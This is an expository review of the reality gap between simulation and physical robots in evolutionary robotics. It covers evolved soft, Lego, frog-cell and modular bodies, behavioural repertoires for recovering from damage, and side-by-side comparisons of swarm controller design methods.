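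Evolution also makes poor use of the data from each trial. An hour-long run on the Oslo robot gave the algorithm 64 pairs of numbers, a speed and a stability score for each candidate. The world model of Li, Krause and Hutter was trained on every time step in a recording of about the same length, but using a model brought back model errors.

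## What happens when an evolved body is built?

Copying an evolved controller onto a robot takes seconds, but an evolved body has to be built. The Oslo robot could change its leg length between trials, but changing the number of legs usually requires building a new robot. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024) describe an automated workshop that can make about ten robots a week. In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024) simulated ten million bodies in a single run, and building them all at that rate would take about 19,000 years.

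Researchers therefore build few of the bodies they evolve. Strgar and colleagues list about fifty searches for robot bodies since 1994, and only about a quarter of them led to a physical machine.

Evolving the body also makes accurate simulation harder. Researchers can measure a fixed robot and tune the simulator to match it. When the body evolves, the simulator has to model machines that don't exist yet, and each of them touches the floor differently, so the size of the reality gap varies from one body to the next. The finished machine also never quite matches the simulated one, because parts come out slightly too heavy, too short or loose.

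### Lego bridges and printed walkers

In the late 1990s, Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack evolved Lego structures, including bridges and crane arms, then built them by hand. Lego structures usually fail at the joints, so their simulator treated the bricks as rigid and gave each joint a limit on the torque (turning force) it could hold. They included safety margins in these limits.

Evolution makes such margins necessary. If fitness rewards a long reach, the search extends an arm until one of its joints is only just within its limit. If the limits were set at the average strength of real joints, about half of those joints would be weaker than the model assumes, and many winning designs would collapse.

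A margin can be cheap. For a horizontal arm of length *L* that weighs *w* per unit of length, the torque at the base is *wL*²/2. If the joint there can hold a torque *T*, the longest possible arm is

*L* = √(2*T*/*w*)

Lowering *T* by 20% shortens the arm by only about 11%. This margin rules out designs that stand up only because the model slightly overestimates a joint's strength, but it doesn't protect against anything the model leaves out, such as a sideways knock.

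Safety margins work for structures because underestimating strength is always safer than overestimating it. With friction, neither error is always safer, because a slippery floor ruins some gaits but helps others that drag a limb.

Lipson and Pollack faced this problem when they evolved moving machines in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000). The machines consisted of bars and of motors that lengthened and shortened, controlled by a small neural network. The simulator allowed only slow movement in which the machine stayed balanced at every moment, which ruled out exploits that depend on momentum, such as the exploding robots. According to Strgar and colleagues, the search covered about 100,000 designs. Lipson and Pollack made three of them with a 3D printer and added the motors by hand.

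Buchanan and colleagues call this the first work to evolve bodies in simulation, make them and compare the two versions. They report that printing took up to 20 hours, and that the real machines moved at different speeds from the simulated ones because the friction model was inaccurate. In several later projects with evolved bodies, researchers also blamed friction.

### Soft robots that moved the wrong way

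Soft bodies might have a wider reality gap than rigid ones because they are harder to simulate, or a narrower one because a soft foot adapts to the floor. Early results were poor. Jonathan Hiller and Lipson built one evolved soft robot, which moved only inside a pressure and vacuum chamber. A silicone robot from a project led by Sam Kriegman changed shape as the simulator predicted but could only pulse in place.

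In *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs*, Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues (2019) then tried to measure the gap across many bodies. Each robot was made of up to eight hollow silicone cubes in a 2 × 2 × 2 grid. Each position in the grid could hold a cube that inflated, a cube that didn't, or nothing, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 designs. These were few enough to simulate them all, so the researchers didn't need evolution.

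The researchers built 108 designs but inflated only nine, so their claim to have transferred 108 designs refers mostly to shape. Of those nine, the two that moved farthest in simulation also moved farthest in reality. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen one time in 36.

However, both of these robots moved in the opposite direction from their simulated versions. Fitness was the distance from the starting point in any direction, so the scores didn't show this. The real robots also went through 90 cycles of inflation and the simulated ones only 23, which makes any agreement in distance less impressive. The disparity measure from the transferability approach compares paths, so it would have been high for both.

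Kriegman and colleagues suspected friction. As a soft robot inflates and deflates, the part that grips better stays put and the other part slides, so the robot reverses direction if the wrong part grips. Their simulator used Coulomb friction, which depends only on how hard two surfaces press together:

friction = μ*N*

Here *N* is the pressing force and μ is a constant. A real silicone surface also sticks to the floor, and it sticks harder when the contact area is larger. An inflated cube bulges and touches the floor at little more than a point, while an uninflated one lies flat.

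The researchers tried many values of μ, and then a finer model that replaced each large cube with 27 small ones. No setting gave the right direction for all nine robots. This suggests that the simulator's equations left out an effect. The omission could also explain why the gap differed from body to body, since an error in modeling how friction depends on contact area matters most for bodies whose contact area changes a lot.

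### Machines made from frog cells

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues built evolved bodies from living cells taken from frog embryos. Skin cells made up the passive parts, and heart muscle cells, which contract by themselves, moved the body. The researchers let the cells stick together, then shaped the lump with fine forceps and a hot wire. The finished bodies were less than a millimetre long and moved by pushing against the bottom of a dish.

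On the first attempt, the team simulated the machines on dry land and let evolution fine-tune the timing of each muscle. This produced powerful bounding gaits that kept the body off the ground 47% of the time. The real machines couldn't do this. They sat in water, always touched the dish, and had muscles whose timing nobody could set.

The team corrected the simulator by adding buoyancy and drag. They also gave each muscle cell a random phase in the contraction cycle, which evolution could not adjust. Designs now had to move well because of their shape and muscle placement, and could no longer exploit exact timing. The new designs touched the ground 93% of the time, up from 53%. As in Bongard and Lipson's loop, tests on the physical machines revealed the simulator's errors, but here people worked out the corrections.

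The best design from each of 100 evolutionary runs then went through two filters:

- The robustness filter shuffled the timing of the muscles and ranked designs by their average speed. It removed bodies that happened to suit one particular pattern of contractions.
- The build filter removed shapes with notches narrower than 100 micrometres, about 12% of body length, because living tissue closes such gaps. A design could otherwise score well thanks to a notch that would soon heal over. The filter also rejected bodies that were more than half muscle, mainly to save energy and leave room for other tissue.

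Kriegman and colleagues cite Jakobi for the idea that resistance to noise in simulation predicts transfer. The T-maze experiment counts against this as a general rule, since the controllers that coped best with simulated variation mostly failed in the real maze. The idea is more convincing in Kriegman and colleagues' study because the noise represented something they knew to be uncertain.

The team made six copies of one design and ran them 27 times for ten minutes each. The copies moved in the predicted direction. When turned upside down, they travelled significantly less far, as the simulator had also predicted. This is a good control because the cells and the amount of muscle stayed the same, so the arrangement of the body must have mattered. But these tests don't show that the simulator predicted the machines' speed.

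### Bodies designed with gradients

Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, replaced evolution's random changes with gradient descent. Their simulator calculates how a small change to any part of the body would affect its speed, so each new design improves many parts of the last one at once. Starting from a random block with holes and muscles, the program produced a legged body in ten designs and less than 30 seconds. In simulation, it moved 0.5 body lengths per second.

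Using so few designs doesn't in itself protect against exploits, because a gradient points towards higher simulated speed whether that speed comes from a better body or from a simulator error.

The team cast the design in silicone and moved it with air pressure. They enlarged the holes, filled the muscles near the edge with passive material and added stiffeners. To check the passive material, they repeated the search with it included from the start and got the same body. They also covered the robot and the floor in cornstarch to match the simulated friction, again changing the physical setup to fit the simulator.

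Matthews and colleagues say that the built robot retained its behaviour. They base this on its moving significantly farther, over six runs, than a second robot built from the random starting design did over five. The random design barely moved in simulation, so this is an easy test to pass. Simulated and real speeds would be hard to compare directly, because the simulated muscles contracted about six times a second and the real ones twice.

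Strgar and colleagues, from the same laboratory, returned to evolving the bodies but used gradients to train a controller for each one. They describe several ways the search went wrong. Their model for flat ground let a foot stop instantly when it landed. On sloping ground, the same model let robots climb walls and hang upside down, so the researchers replaced it there. In some robots, the springs became unstable and threw the body a long way. The researchers discarded any robot whose score was infinite or jumped sharply between training steps, which removed less than 1% of the candidates.

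Tall "leaning towers" also evolved, which scored by falling over, as Karl Sims's rigid creatures had. A filter for unstable physics wouldn't catch these.

Bodies in the main runs could have up to 453 springs. For the robot they meant to build, Strgar and colleagues ran a separate search that allowed at most two active springs. They then filtered the results for the designs that were easiest to make and built one from printed parts and metal springs that expand when heated.

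In one of the few direct comparisons of speed, the simulated design moved 0.6 body lengths in five cycles and the real robot moved 0.8. When the researchers replaced an active spring with a passive one, the robot stopped moving. With some added weight it moved again, but backwards, so the arrangement of the springs mattered.

The experiment on the real robot tested the body more than the controller. In simulation, the controller used feedback from the body. On the real robot, the researchers switched the springs on and off by hand to imitate the simulated movement, without that feedback, so the result doesn't show that the trained controller would have worked there.

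### A gap that depends on the body

Researchers have to run several bodies on the same task to find out how the gap varies. Lan, De Carlo and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies*, using robots made of printed bricks and motorised hinges. They simulated nine bodies. Six had one of two basic shapes, called spider and gecko, and three were "babies" created by mutating or combining these. A learning algorithm trained each body to walk in five directions.

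They built one spider, one gecko and one baby, and tested the best three controllers for each direction. Each controller ran three times, making 135 one-minute runs over about two weeks. Most controllers scored lower than in simulation, but three of the 45 scored higher. Each set of three was chosen from as many as 15,000 candidates. Choosing the best scores in simulation favours controllers whose simulated scores are too high, so this selection would by itself produce some drop in score.

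The robots mostly walked in the right direction, each in its own style. The spider could move in any direction without turning, while the gecko and the baby followed curves. Lan and colleagues list some causes of error that also affect controller-only experiments, such as friction and a draining battery, and others that come from building the bodies. For example, a leg that ends a millimetre above the floor because of careless assembly may slide instead of pushing. They thought errors in weight affected the gecko and the baby most.

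*Soft Robots Learn to Crawl* (2022) found similar variation when a program designed soft robots and their gaits together. The resulting robots beat an expert's design, but simulation errors made some transfer less well than others.

Buchanan and colleagues call this variation the "heterogenous reality gap". Their Autonomous Robot Evolution project evolves robots with printed bodies of almost any shape, fitted with wheels, legs and sensors. The robots' task was to visit as many of an arena's 64 floor tiles as possible. The team picked six evolved robots with different combinations of parts. Each had visited between 14 and 18 tiles in simulation.

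On the real floor, the wheeled robots tended to get stuck on the small ridges between tiles, so their scores were consistently poor. The legged robots did better on average but varied more from trial to trial. The six robots' simulated scores had been nearly equal.

The researchers then let each robot learn after assembly. They tested 100 random variations of its controller on the real robot and reran the best one ten times to check that its score wasn't just luck. All six robots improved, and the wheeled ones seemed to improve most.

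Learning on the robot can repair a controller that exploited errors in the simulator, but it can't add a leg or reposition a wheel. Learning also changes which bodies score best. Buchanan and colleagues expect that, among the same robots, selection before learning would favour legs and selection after learning would favour wheels.

Buchanan and colleagues also joined simulated and physical evolution in one loop. Ten simulated populations produced 500 designs, and the researchers chose five to build based on fitness and how unusual the bodies were. The best of the five then seeded the next round of simulation. Over four rounds they made 20 robots. Scores before learning rose from the first round to the second but fell in the third. They suggest that the simulation may have moved towards bodies that don't transfer. With five robots a round, the fall may also have been chance.

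Making the robots was a large part of the difficulty. Printing a body took about four hours on average, and then a robotic arm attached the other parts in three to six minutes. The arm had no camera or other feedback, and only 11 of the 20 assemblies succeeded. Some failed because a cable missed its socket or the arm didn't grip a part. At the workshop's normal rate, a run with 1,000 robots would take 23 months.

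### Evolving with ready-made legs

Standard parts avoid much of this work. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), from Kriegman's group at Northwestern University, describes legs that are complete robots, each with its own battery, motor, sensors and computer. A design algorithm searches for good ways to combine the legs, and people bolt them together. In a news report, *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you*, Howard (2026) writes that a single leg can roll, turn and jump. Howard also describes the combined machines running, righting themselves when flipped over and finding new ways to move after losing a limb.

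Engineers can measure the motor, weight and joint of a module like this once and use the results for every body. Evolution can't produce a shape that is impossible to print or a motor that doesn't exist. Different bodies still put different loads on the modules and touch the ground differently, so the gap can vary between them. Videos of the machines running show that evolved bodies can be fast and sturdy, but measuring the gap also requires the simulated speed of each machine.

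*Make it Walk* (Song, 2026) also returns to Lego, with a program that designs the body and control of Lego walkers together. The program adds a pair of printed, non-circular gears to each leg to guide the foot along a chosen path. Because the gears fix much of the movement mechanically, a search has less freedom to exploit the simulator. Song's team designed a variety of walkers and built some of them.

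### Who chooses what gets built

Builders rarely make a random sample of what the search produced:

| Work | Designs available | Designs built and run | How the builders chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kriegman and colleagues, silicone cubes | 6,561 | 9 | Seven full cubes and two with a limb |
| Kriegman and colleagues, frog cells | 100 winners | 1, in six copies | Most robust design that passed the build filter |
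| Lan and colleagues | 9 | 3 | The smallest body of each shape |
| Matthews and colleagues | 100 optimised | 1, plus a random body | The result of the first run |
| Strgar and colleagues | A population evolved with at most two active springs | 1 | Ease of manufacture |
| Buchanan and colleagues, comparison of bodies | A set of evolved robots | 6 | Different combinations of parts |

These choices are reasonable, because they help builders avoid spending a week on a robot that will fall apart, but they also hide failures. Suppose a search produces 100 winning designs, of which 30 would work if built. A builder with good judgement rejects 80 and keeps 20, of which 12 would work. A robot built from one of those 20 has a 60% chance of working, twice the rate for all 100 designs.

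A single success is weak evidence even about the designs that passed the filter. If only one in ten of them worked, a builder who tried just one would still have a 10% chance of success. Six copies of one frog-cell design show that the builders can make that design reliably, but they give no evidence about whether the other 99 designs would work.

Matthews and colleagues avoided part of this problem by building the result of their first run instead of the best of 100. Buchanan and colleagues' six robots are more informative about the gap because they had similar simulated scores but different bodies. To estimate how often evolved bodies work, a team would have to choose designs at random from the winners, try to build them all, and count as failures any that couldn't be assembled. Including some designs with low simulated scores would also show whether the simulator had been giving low scores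 to good bodies.

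## Can a robot pick a working behaviour from thousands found in simulation?

Building five bodies takes weeks, but a robot can try five controllers in under a minute. It can therefore recover quickly from a wrong first choice, provided its other choices are really different. Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret built a method on this idea. A simulator produces thousands of gaits, each the best found of its kind, and the robot tries a few until one works well enough. Researchers call such a collection a behavioural repertoire.

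The method was tested on robots with damaged legs. The damage makes the reality gap wider than usual because the simulator models an intact robot, so the damage adds to the simulator's ordinary errors.

### Searching after the damage

Two years earlier, members of the same group had tackled the problem with T-Resilience, which applies the transferability approach to a damaged robot. A gait that relies on a missing leg has a high disparity, so evolution comes to select against it.

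In each run, Koos and colleagues evolved 100 gaits for 1,000 generations in a simulation of the intact robot. Every 40 generations, the real robot ran one randomly chosen gait for three seconds and estimated how far it had walked with a depth camera on its back. A statistical model then learned to predict the disparity between simulation and reality from the simulated pattern of footfalls.

The experiment covered five kinds of damage, with five runs for each. The median gaits covered 30 to 65 cm in three seconds, while a standard hand-designed gait covered at most 26 cm on the damaged robot. A local search on the robot with the same number of physical trials did worse in every case, although the difference was not significant when a hind leg was missing. In that case, about half of the trials tipped the robot over, and the software discarded them.

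In several runs, the local search also produced gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance travelled, and it kept them because it selected gaits by that estimate. T-Resilience used the estimate only to check how well a gait matched its simulation, so an inflated distance counted against the gait. Such a gait would pass this check only if the simulator also overestimated its distance by about the same amount.

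A run took 20 minutes, but the robot was active for only about six. Most of the rest was computing, much of which a robot can do before it is damaged.

### One gait of each kind

In the later method, the computing comes first. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, which *Nature* published in 2015, introduced an algorithm called MAP-Elites to fill the repertoire. It sorts gaits into a grid according to how they move. For a six-legged robot, they described each gait by six numbers, the share of time that each leg touches the ground. They rounded each number to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The algorithm works like this:

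1. Simulate 400 random controllers, each a list of 36 numbers, and put each one in the cell that matches its gait.
2. Pick a stored controller at random, copy it and change some of its numbers.
3. Simulate the copy for five seconds, and record how far it walks and which cell it belongs to.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or holds a slower gait, and otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2.

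Forty million rounds took about two weeks on a 16-core computer and filled about 13,000 cells. The same trials would have taken a real robot more than six years of walking.

A controller competes only with others in its cell, so a gait that hardly uses the left middle leg survives even if many six-legged gaits are faster. Copies often land in a different cell from their parents, so a good gait of one kind can lead to a good gait of another, which makes the search efficient. After 20 million simulations, the stored gaits averaged 0.22 metres a second, compared with 0.06 for gaits found by random sampling, which also filled only two thirds as many cells.

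### Correcting the scores after a trial

When the robot detects that it has slowed down, it tries the gait with the highest simulated speed. A Gaussian process then corrects the predicted speeds for the whole repertoire and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

The size of each correction depends on how similar two gaits are. If *d* is the distance between their two sets of six numbers, their similarity is

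*k* = (1 + √5*d*/ρ + 5*d*²/3ρ²) · e^(−√5*d*/ρ)

Cully and colleagues set ρ to 0.4. Similarity is then 1 for identical gaits, 0.75 at a distance of 0.25, and almost zero at a distance of 1. After one trial, leaving out a tiny allowance for measurement noise,

predicted speed = simulated speed + *k* × (real speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

The prediction's uncertainty is √(1 − *k*²). The robot next tries the gait with the highest sum of predicted speed and 0.05 times the uncertainty, so a gait unlike any tested one gets a small bonus.

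Suppose that gait A has a simulated speed of 0.40 metres a second but manages only 0.10 on the damaged robot. The error is −0.30, and it spreads to three other gaits like this:

| Gait | Distance from A | Similarity to A | Simulated speed | Predicted speed after the trial | With uncertainty bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
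| C | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| D | 1 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Gait B looked second best before the trial, but it is so similar to A that its predicted speed falls by more than half. The robot tries D next, although D had the lowest simulated speed of the four.

The search stops when the fastest gait tried so far reaches 90% of the highest speed predicted for any remaining gait. If the robot walks at 0.30 with gait D and no remaining prediction is above 0.33, it keeps D.

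For a gait unlike any tested on the robot, the Gaussian process predicts the simulated speed, whereas the quadruped's surrogate model predicted an average. Its corrections can also be positive or negative, unlike disparity, which measures only the size of the gap between simulation and reality. A gait that performs better on the robot than in simulation therefore raises the predictions for similar gaits.

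### A minute to recover

The researchers made eight repertoires and ran the search five times with each in six conditions, 240 runs in all. For comparison, they used a hand-designed gait that always keeps at least three feet on the ground. These are speeds in metres a second, with medians for the gaits the robot chose:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait chosen from the repertoire |
| --- | --- | --- |
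| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With real damage, the median search took eight trials and 66 seconds. One run in twenty took more than 134 seconds, and only two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials. The damaged robot walked roughly as fast as it did with T-Resilience, so the main gain was the time saved.

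The undamaged robot gives the cleanest measure of the reality gap. The search would have stopped after one trial if the top-scoring gait had come within 10% of its simulated speed. This almost never happened, and the median was three trials. The best of about 13,000 stored gaits therefore nearly always fell clearly short of its simulated speed, as the optimiser's curse would predict. Two more trials were usually enough to find a gait about 30% faster than the hand-designed one.

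The hand-designed gait is a weak opponent on a damaged robot, because nobody designed it for five legs. Cully and colleagues made a stronger comparison in simulation by removing each leg in turn and leaving out parts of their method. Each version had 480 runs:

| Method | Speed after 17 trials | Speed after 150 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random picks from the repertoire | 0.21 | 0.26 |
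| Gaussian process without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Local search within the repertoire | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process without a repertoire | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Local search without a repertoire | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The repertoire matters most. A robot that tried 17 stored gaits at random and kept the fastest reached about 80% of the full method's speed. Neither method that searched the 36 numbers directly found a gait that worked. This fits the suspicion that much of the transferability approach's success in the T-maze came from trying several different controllers on the robot.

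However, the "damaged robot" in this comparison was a modified version of the simulator that had produced the repertoire. A gait that exploited the physics engine would have worked equally well in both. The table therefore shows how each part of the method helps with a missing leg, but provides little evidence about whether it helps with gaits that exploit the simulator.

### Why variety protects against exploits

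An ordinary evolutionary run produces one winner, so the run fails if that winner relies on errors in the simulator. In a repertoire, such a gait fills only one cell among many. The robot may well try it first, but one trial reveals the fault and lowers the predictions for similar gaits, many of which probably share it. If the simulator overrates three separate families of gaits, the robot can expect to waste about three trials.

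The final choice also rests on better evidence. The robot chooses among a handful of measured speeds, whereas an ordinary run chooses among thousands or millions of simulated ones. Measured speeds contain errors too, but these are much smaller than the simulator's, and the best of eight trials overestimates the true speed by at most about 1.4 standard deviations of the measurement error on average.

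This protection depends on accurate measurement. The 2015 robot measured its speed with a depth camera and had no equivalent of T-Resilience's check against the simulation. The researchers counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero, because the software sometimes returned absurd values when the robot flipped over. An overestimate that stayed under two metres could still have ended the search with a poor gait. This was probably rare, since the typical reading in 40 test walks was about 2% too low.

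The repertoire also keeps gaits whose speed the simulator underestimates. Selection on simulated speed alone would have discarded them, but a gait stays in the repertoire if it is the fastest in its cell in simulation. The robot may try an underestimated gait once the predictions for more promising gaits have fallen.

### False scores inside the grid

Each cell still undergoes intense selection, because forty million simulations for 13,000 filled cells is about 3,000 candidates per cell. A gait that exploits simulator errors can therefore permanently displace one that doesn't.

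The harm done by behaviours that exploit simulator errors depends on which cells of the grid they fill. A simulated robot that explodes and flies through the air would fall in or near the cell for gaits in which no leg touches the ground, where it would displace little of value. An error in how feet slip could raise scores all over the grid, and gaits that don't rely on the error might then lose in most cells. Nobody counted the exploits in the 2015 repertoires, so it is unclear how often either happened.

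*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes how random errors cause similar problems. As with the AIBO's overrated gaits, a slow controller that scores well because of a sensor glitch keeps its place until another controller gets an even higher score by luck, so the stored scores become unrealistic over time. A glitch can also put a controller in the wrong cell. If a fast four-legged gait gets into a cell meant for three-legged gaits, no true three-legged gait can compete with it, and the robot loses the gait it would need if a leg is damaged.

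To correct for lucky scores, Extract-ME uses a quarter of its simulations to retest stored controllers. It takes a controller out of the grid, tests it again, combines the new result with the old ones and puts the controller back in whichever cell it now belongs. Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, so another can take over if the best one's score turns out to have been luck. On a set of standard test problems, Extract-ME did at least as well as the best existing method for each.

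Predicted disparity could help with a simulator's systematic errors, which retesting can't correct. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report combining the transferability approach with a related repertoire algorithm, so that a few short trials on the robot influenced which gaits the algorithm stored. This repertoire let a six-legged robot walk in any direction.

### When nothing in the repertoire works

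Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin. Its repertoire held more than 11,000 postures, one for each position of the gripper. They tried 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, with 15 runs each. With 12 of the combinations, the arm always got within 5 cm of the centre of the bin. With the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the postures that would have worked were too different from anything in the repertoire.

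The researchers blame their design of the grid, which distinguished postures only by where the gripper ended up. Of the postures that reached a given point, the grid kept only the one with the most equal joint angles, but an arm with a stuck joint may need one of the others.

The choice of measurements used to describe a gait mattered less for the walking robot. In simulation, the researchers tried ten other descriptions in place of the six ground-contact numbers, and then tried sets of six measurements drawn at random from a list of 63. The random sets gave a median speed of 0.232 metres a second after 17 trials, compared with 0.241 for the original. Legged robots can walk in many ways, so almost any varied collection will probably include some gaits that avoid the damaged leg.

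### Recovering without going back to the start

In the 2015 experiment, the robot tested each gait separately and ignored its surroundings. A robot stuck in a damaged building can't test gaits this way, because the next one might walk it into a wall. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) describes a method that lets the robot learn while it carries on with its task.

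The repertoire held about 1,500 three-second movements of a six-legged robot, sorted by where each was predicted to take it. Gaussian processes corrected these predictions after every movement. A planning program then simulated many sequences of movements, using the corrected predictions and their uncertainty, and chose the one most likely to reach the target without hitting an obstacle. The robot made the first movement in that sequence, and the program planned again.

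The researchers removed a middle leg from a physical robot and gave it a series of targets 2.8 metres apart. In one arena it needed a median of 13 movements per target, compared with 28 when it planned with the uncorrected repertoire. In the other it needed 18 instead of 25. There were only five runs in each arena, but both differences were statistically significant.

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues say that corrections helped the physical robot more than the simulated ones because it had to cope with the reality gap as well as the damage. That is plausible, although the simulated robots were damaged differently. Even without corrections, the repertoire got the physical robot to its targets, whereas a simulated robot that learned movements from scratch had not reached any after 100 attempts.

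The method was slow, taking up to a minute to plan each three-second movement. It also needed motion capture cameras to track the robot and a map of the obstacles. The robot could choose only from movements that suited an intact body. Better movements for five legs very likely exist, and Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues suggest updating the simulator from time to time and generating a new repertoire.

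### Trials that can hurt the robot

Every method in this family depends on trying behaviours that may fail, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that this can endanger the robot and anyone nearby. The danger is greater after damage, when predictions are least reliable. The 2015 search penalised a fall only with a low score, so it would try a risky gait as readily as a safe one with the same predicted speed. A 2016 follow-up by Papaspyros and others adds safety constraints to the search.

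In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) dealt with safety while building the repertoire. Their system, URSA, learned from five hours of walking on a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, without a physics simulator. The designers defined which states were safe, mainly those in which the robot stays upright. The system stored only behaviour from those states and trained its controller to avoid the others. This can't prevent every fall during learning, because the controller first has to learn which movements cause falls.

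URSA still trains its controller inside a learned world model, but the robot keeps running the latest controller and adding the results to the data. This can expose errors in the model that the controller has begun to exploit.

After training, the researchers disabled joints or whole legs and used the 2015 search to pick behaviours from the repertoire. The robot did better than two other learning systems in three of five kinds of damage, with two runs of each system. In simulation, one of the other systems performed better when whole legs failed. It had learned only eight gaits, all required to be nearly as fast as the best. With severe damage, these few very good gaits were more useful than the 4,096 much more varied behaviours that Grillotti and colleagues had stored.

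## Which methods held up when tested side by side?

Most results so far come from separate experiments, each with its own robot, task and definition of success. Few studies have tested several methods on the same transfer from simulation to reality. The T-maze comparison did, but with one robot and one task. The largest comparisons used robot swarms, groups in which every robot runs the same controller and none is in charge. Most of these swarm comparisons come from IRIDIA, a laboratory in Brussels.

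### Nine ways of evolving a network

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compares nine methods that evolve neural networks. The simplest, EvoStick, keeps the best 20 networks in a population of 100 and fills the other 80 places with mutated copies of them. The other eight are versions of three more advanced algorithms. Two of these, CMA-ES and xNES, represent the population as a statistical distribution and shift it towards better networks. The third, NEAT, evolves a network's structure as well as its weights.

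The robots were 20 e-pucks in a walled arena of about five square metres. They had five missions:

| Mission | Task | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregation | Gather on either of two black areas | Robots on the more crowded area, summed over time |
| Homing | Gather on one black area | Robots there at the end |
| Foraging | Carry imaginary items from black areas to a white nest | Round trips |
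| Shelter | Gather in an area walled on three sides | Robots inside, summed over time |
| Directional gate | Cross a gate from north to south | Correct crossings minus wrong ones |

Each method produced ten controllers per mission, using up to 200,000 simulation runs per controller. The simulator used models based on measurements of real e-pucks, added noise and varied the starting positions, so every method had the usual protection against the reality gap. However, it was not one of Jakobi's minimal simulations.

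Hasselmann and colleagues added two other controllers for comparison. RandomWalk makes the robot drive straight until it meets an obstacle, turn for a random time and drive on. Chocolate, an earlier method from the same laboratory, assembles controllers from ready-made behaviours.

In simulation, all nine evolutionary methods clearly beat RandomWalk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the robots, they did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than RandomWalk, and the few differences seen among the nine in simulation disappeared. The researchers checked this with a Friedman test, which compares the methods' ranks and so can combine scores in different units, such as round trips and robots in a shelter.

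The real robots tended to cluster against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues suspect that the simulator had too little friction, so that simulated robots slid along walls and past each other where real ones got stuck. The simulated robots also moved together in circles, while some of the real ones followed squashed, irregular paths, probably because no two e-pucks are exactly alike.

RandomWalk's score hardly changed between simulation and reality. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the evolved networks had overfitted to it. RandomWalk is a clever control because it was not selected for its simulated score. But it uses only the robot's wheels and obstacle sensors, so its stable score is weak evidence that the light sensors and the sensors that locate other robots were simulated accurately. Chocolate's controllers can use all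 of these, and they lost much less performance than the networks, which is better evidence that the simulator was good enough.

### Fewer behaviours to choose from

Chocolate has six behaviours: explore, stop, move towards the light, move away from it, approach other robots and move away from them. It also has six conditions for switching between them, such as a black floor or a certain number of neighbours. An optimisation algorithm combines these modules into a controller with at most four states and sets their parameters. For example, a robot might approach its neighbours until the floor turns black, then stop and, at each moment, have a fixed chance of setting off again.

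In machine learning, a very flexible model can fit accidental features of its training data and then predict new data badly. A more restricted model can't fit those features as closely, though it may also miss real patterns. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) treats the reality gap as the same kind of problem, with the simulator in place of the training data and the robot in place of the new data. If so, a method that can produce fewer behaviours has fewer ways to exploit the simulator's errors.

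A press release from the Université libre de Bruxelles gives the example of robots that have to travel back and forth between two areas. Evolution may find a circular path that touches both, which is very efficient in simulation, but a real robot will miss the areas if one wheel is slightly the wrong size. A robot whose wheels are 5 cm apart drives in a circle one metre across when its outer wheel moves about 10.5% faster than its inner one. If the outer wheel is 1% too large, the difference rises to about 11.6% and the circle shrinks to 91 cm. Chocolate can't directly produce a circular path because none of its behaviours is driving in a circle.

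Francesca and colleagues tested the idea on people as well as algorithms. Five researchers with experience of robot swarms each set a task without knowing which design methods would be tested. Each then designed controllers for two tasks set by the others, with four hours for each. For one they could write any program, and for the other they could only combine the ready-made modules. They could test their work in simulation but not on the robots.

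On the real robots, people who had to use the modules did significantly better than people who could write anything, which surprised the researchers taking part. The freely written programs also lost more performance in moving from simulation to the robots, even though they had not been evolved. In a second experiment, Chocolate outperformed the people using modules. The two experiments took 350 runs with 20 robots.

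These results fit the hypothesis, but some of Chocolate's advantage may come from how well its modules are designed rather than from the limits they impose. Experts wrote the modules for this robot, and every behaviour except stopping includes obstacle avoidance. That matters in the 2021 comparison, where the evolved networks failed mainly because robots got stuck against walls and each other.

The nine evolutionary methods also count against a simple version of the hypothesis, that a smaller space of behaviours is enough by itself to improve transfer. EvoStick's networks had 50 weights and those with a hidden layer had about 350, but the smaller networks did not transfer better to the robots. Fifty freely adjustable weights may be enough to exploit a simulator, since the quadruped in the transferability experiments needed only two parameters to do so.

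Chocolate differs from its predecessor, Vanilla, only because it uses a stronger optimisation algorithm. It did better than Vanilla on the real robots, although one might expect a stronger search to exploit the simulator more because of the optimizer's curse. When most of the available behaviours transfer, a higher simulated score is more likely to mean a better controller. The more advanced evolutionary algorithms brought no such benefit in the 2021 comparison.

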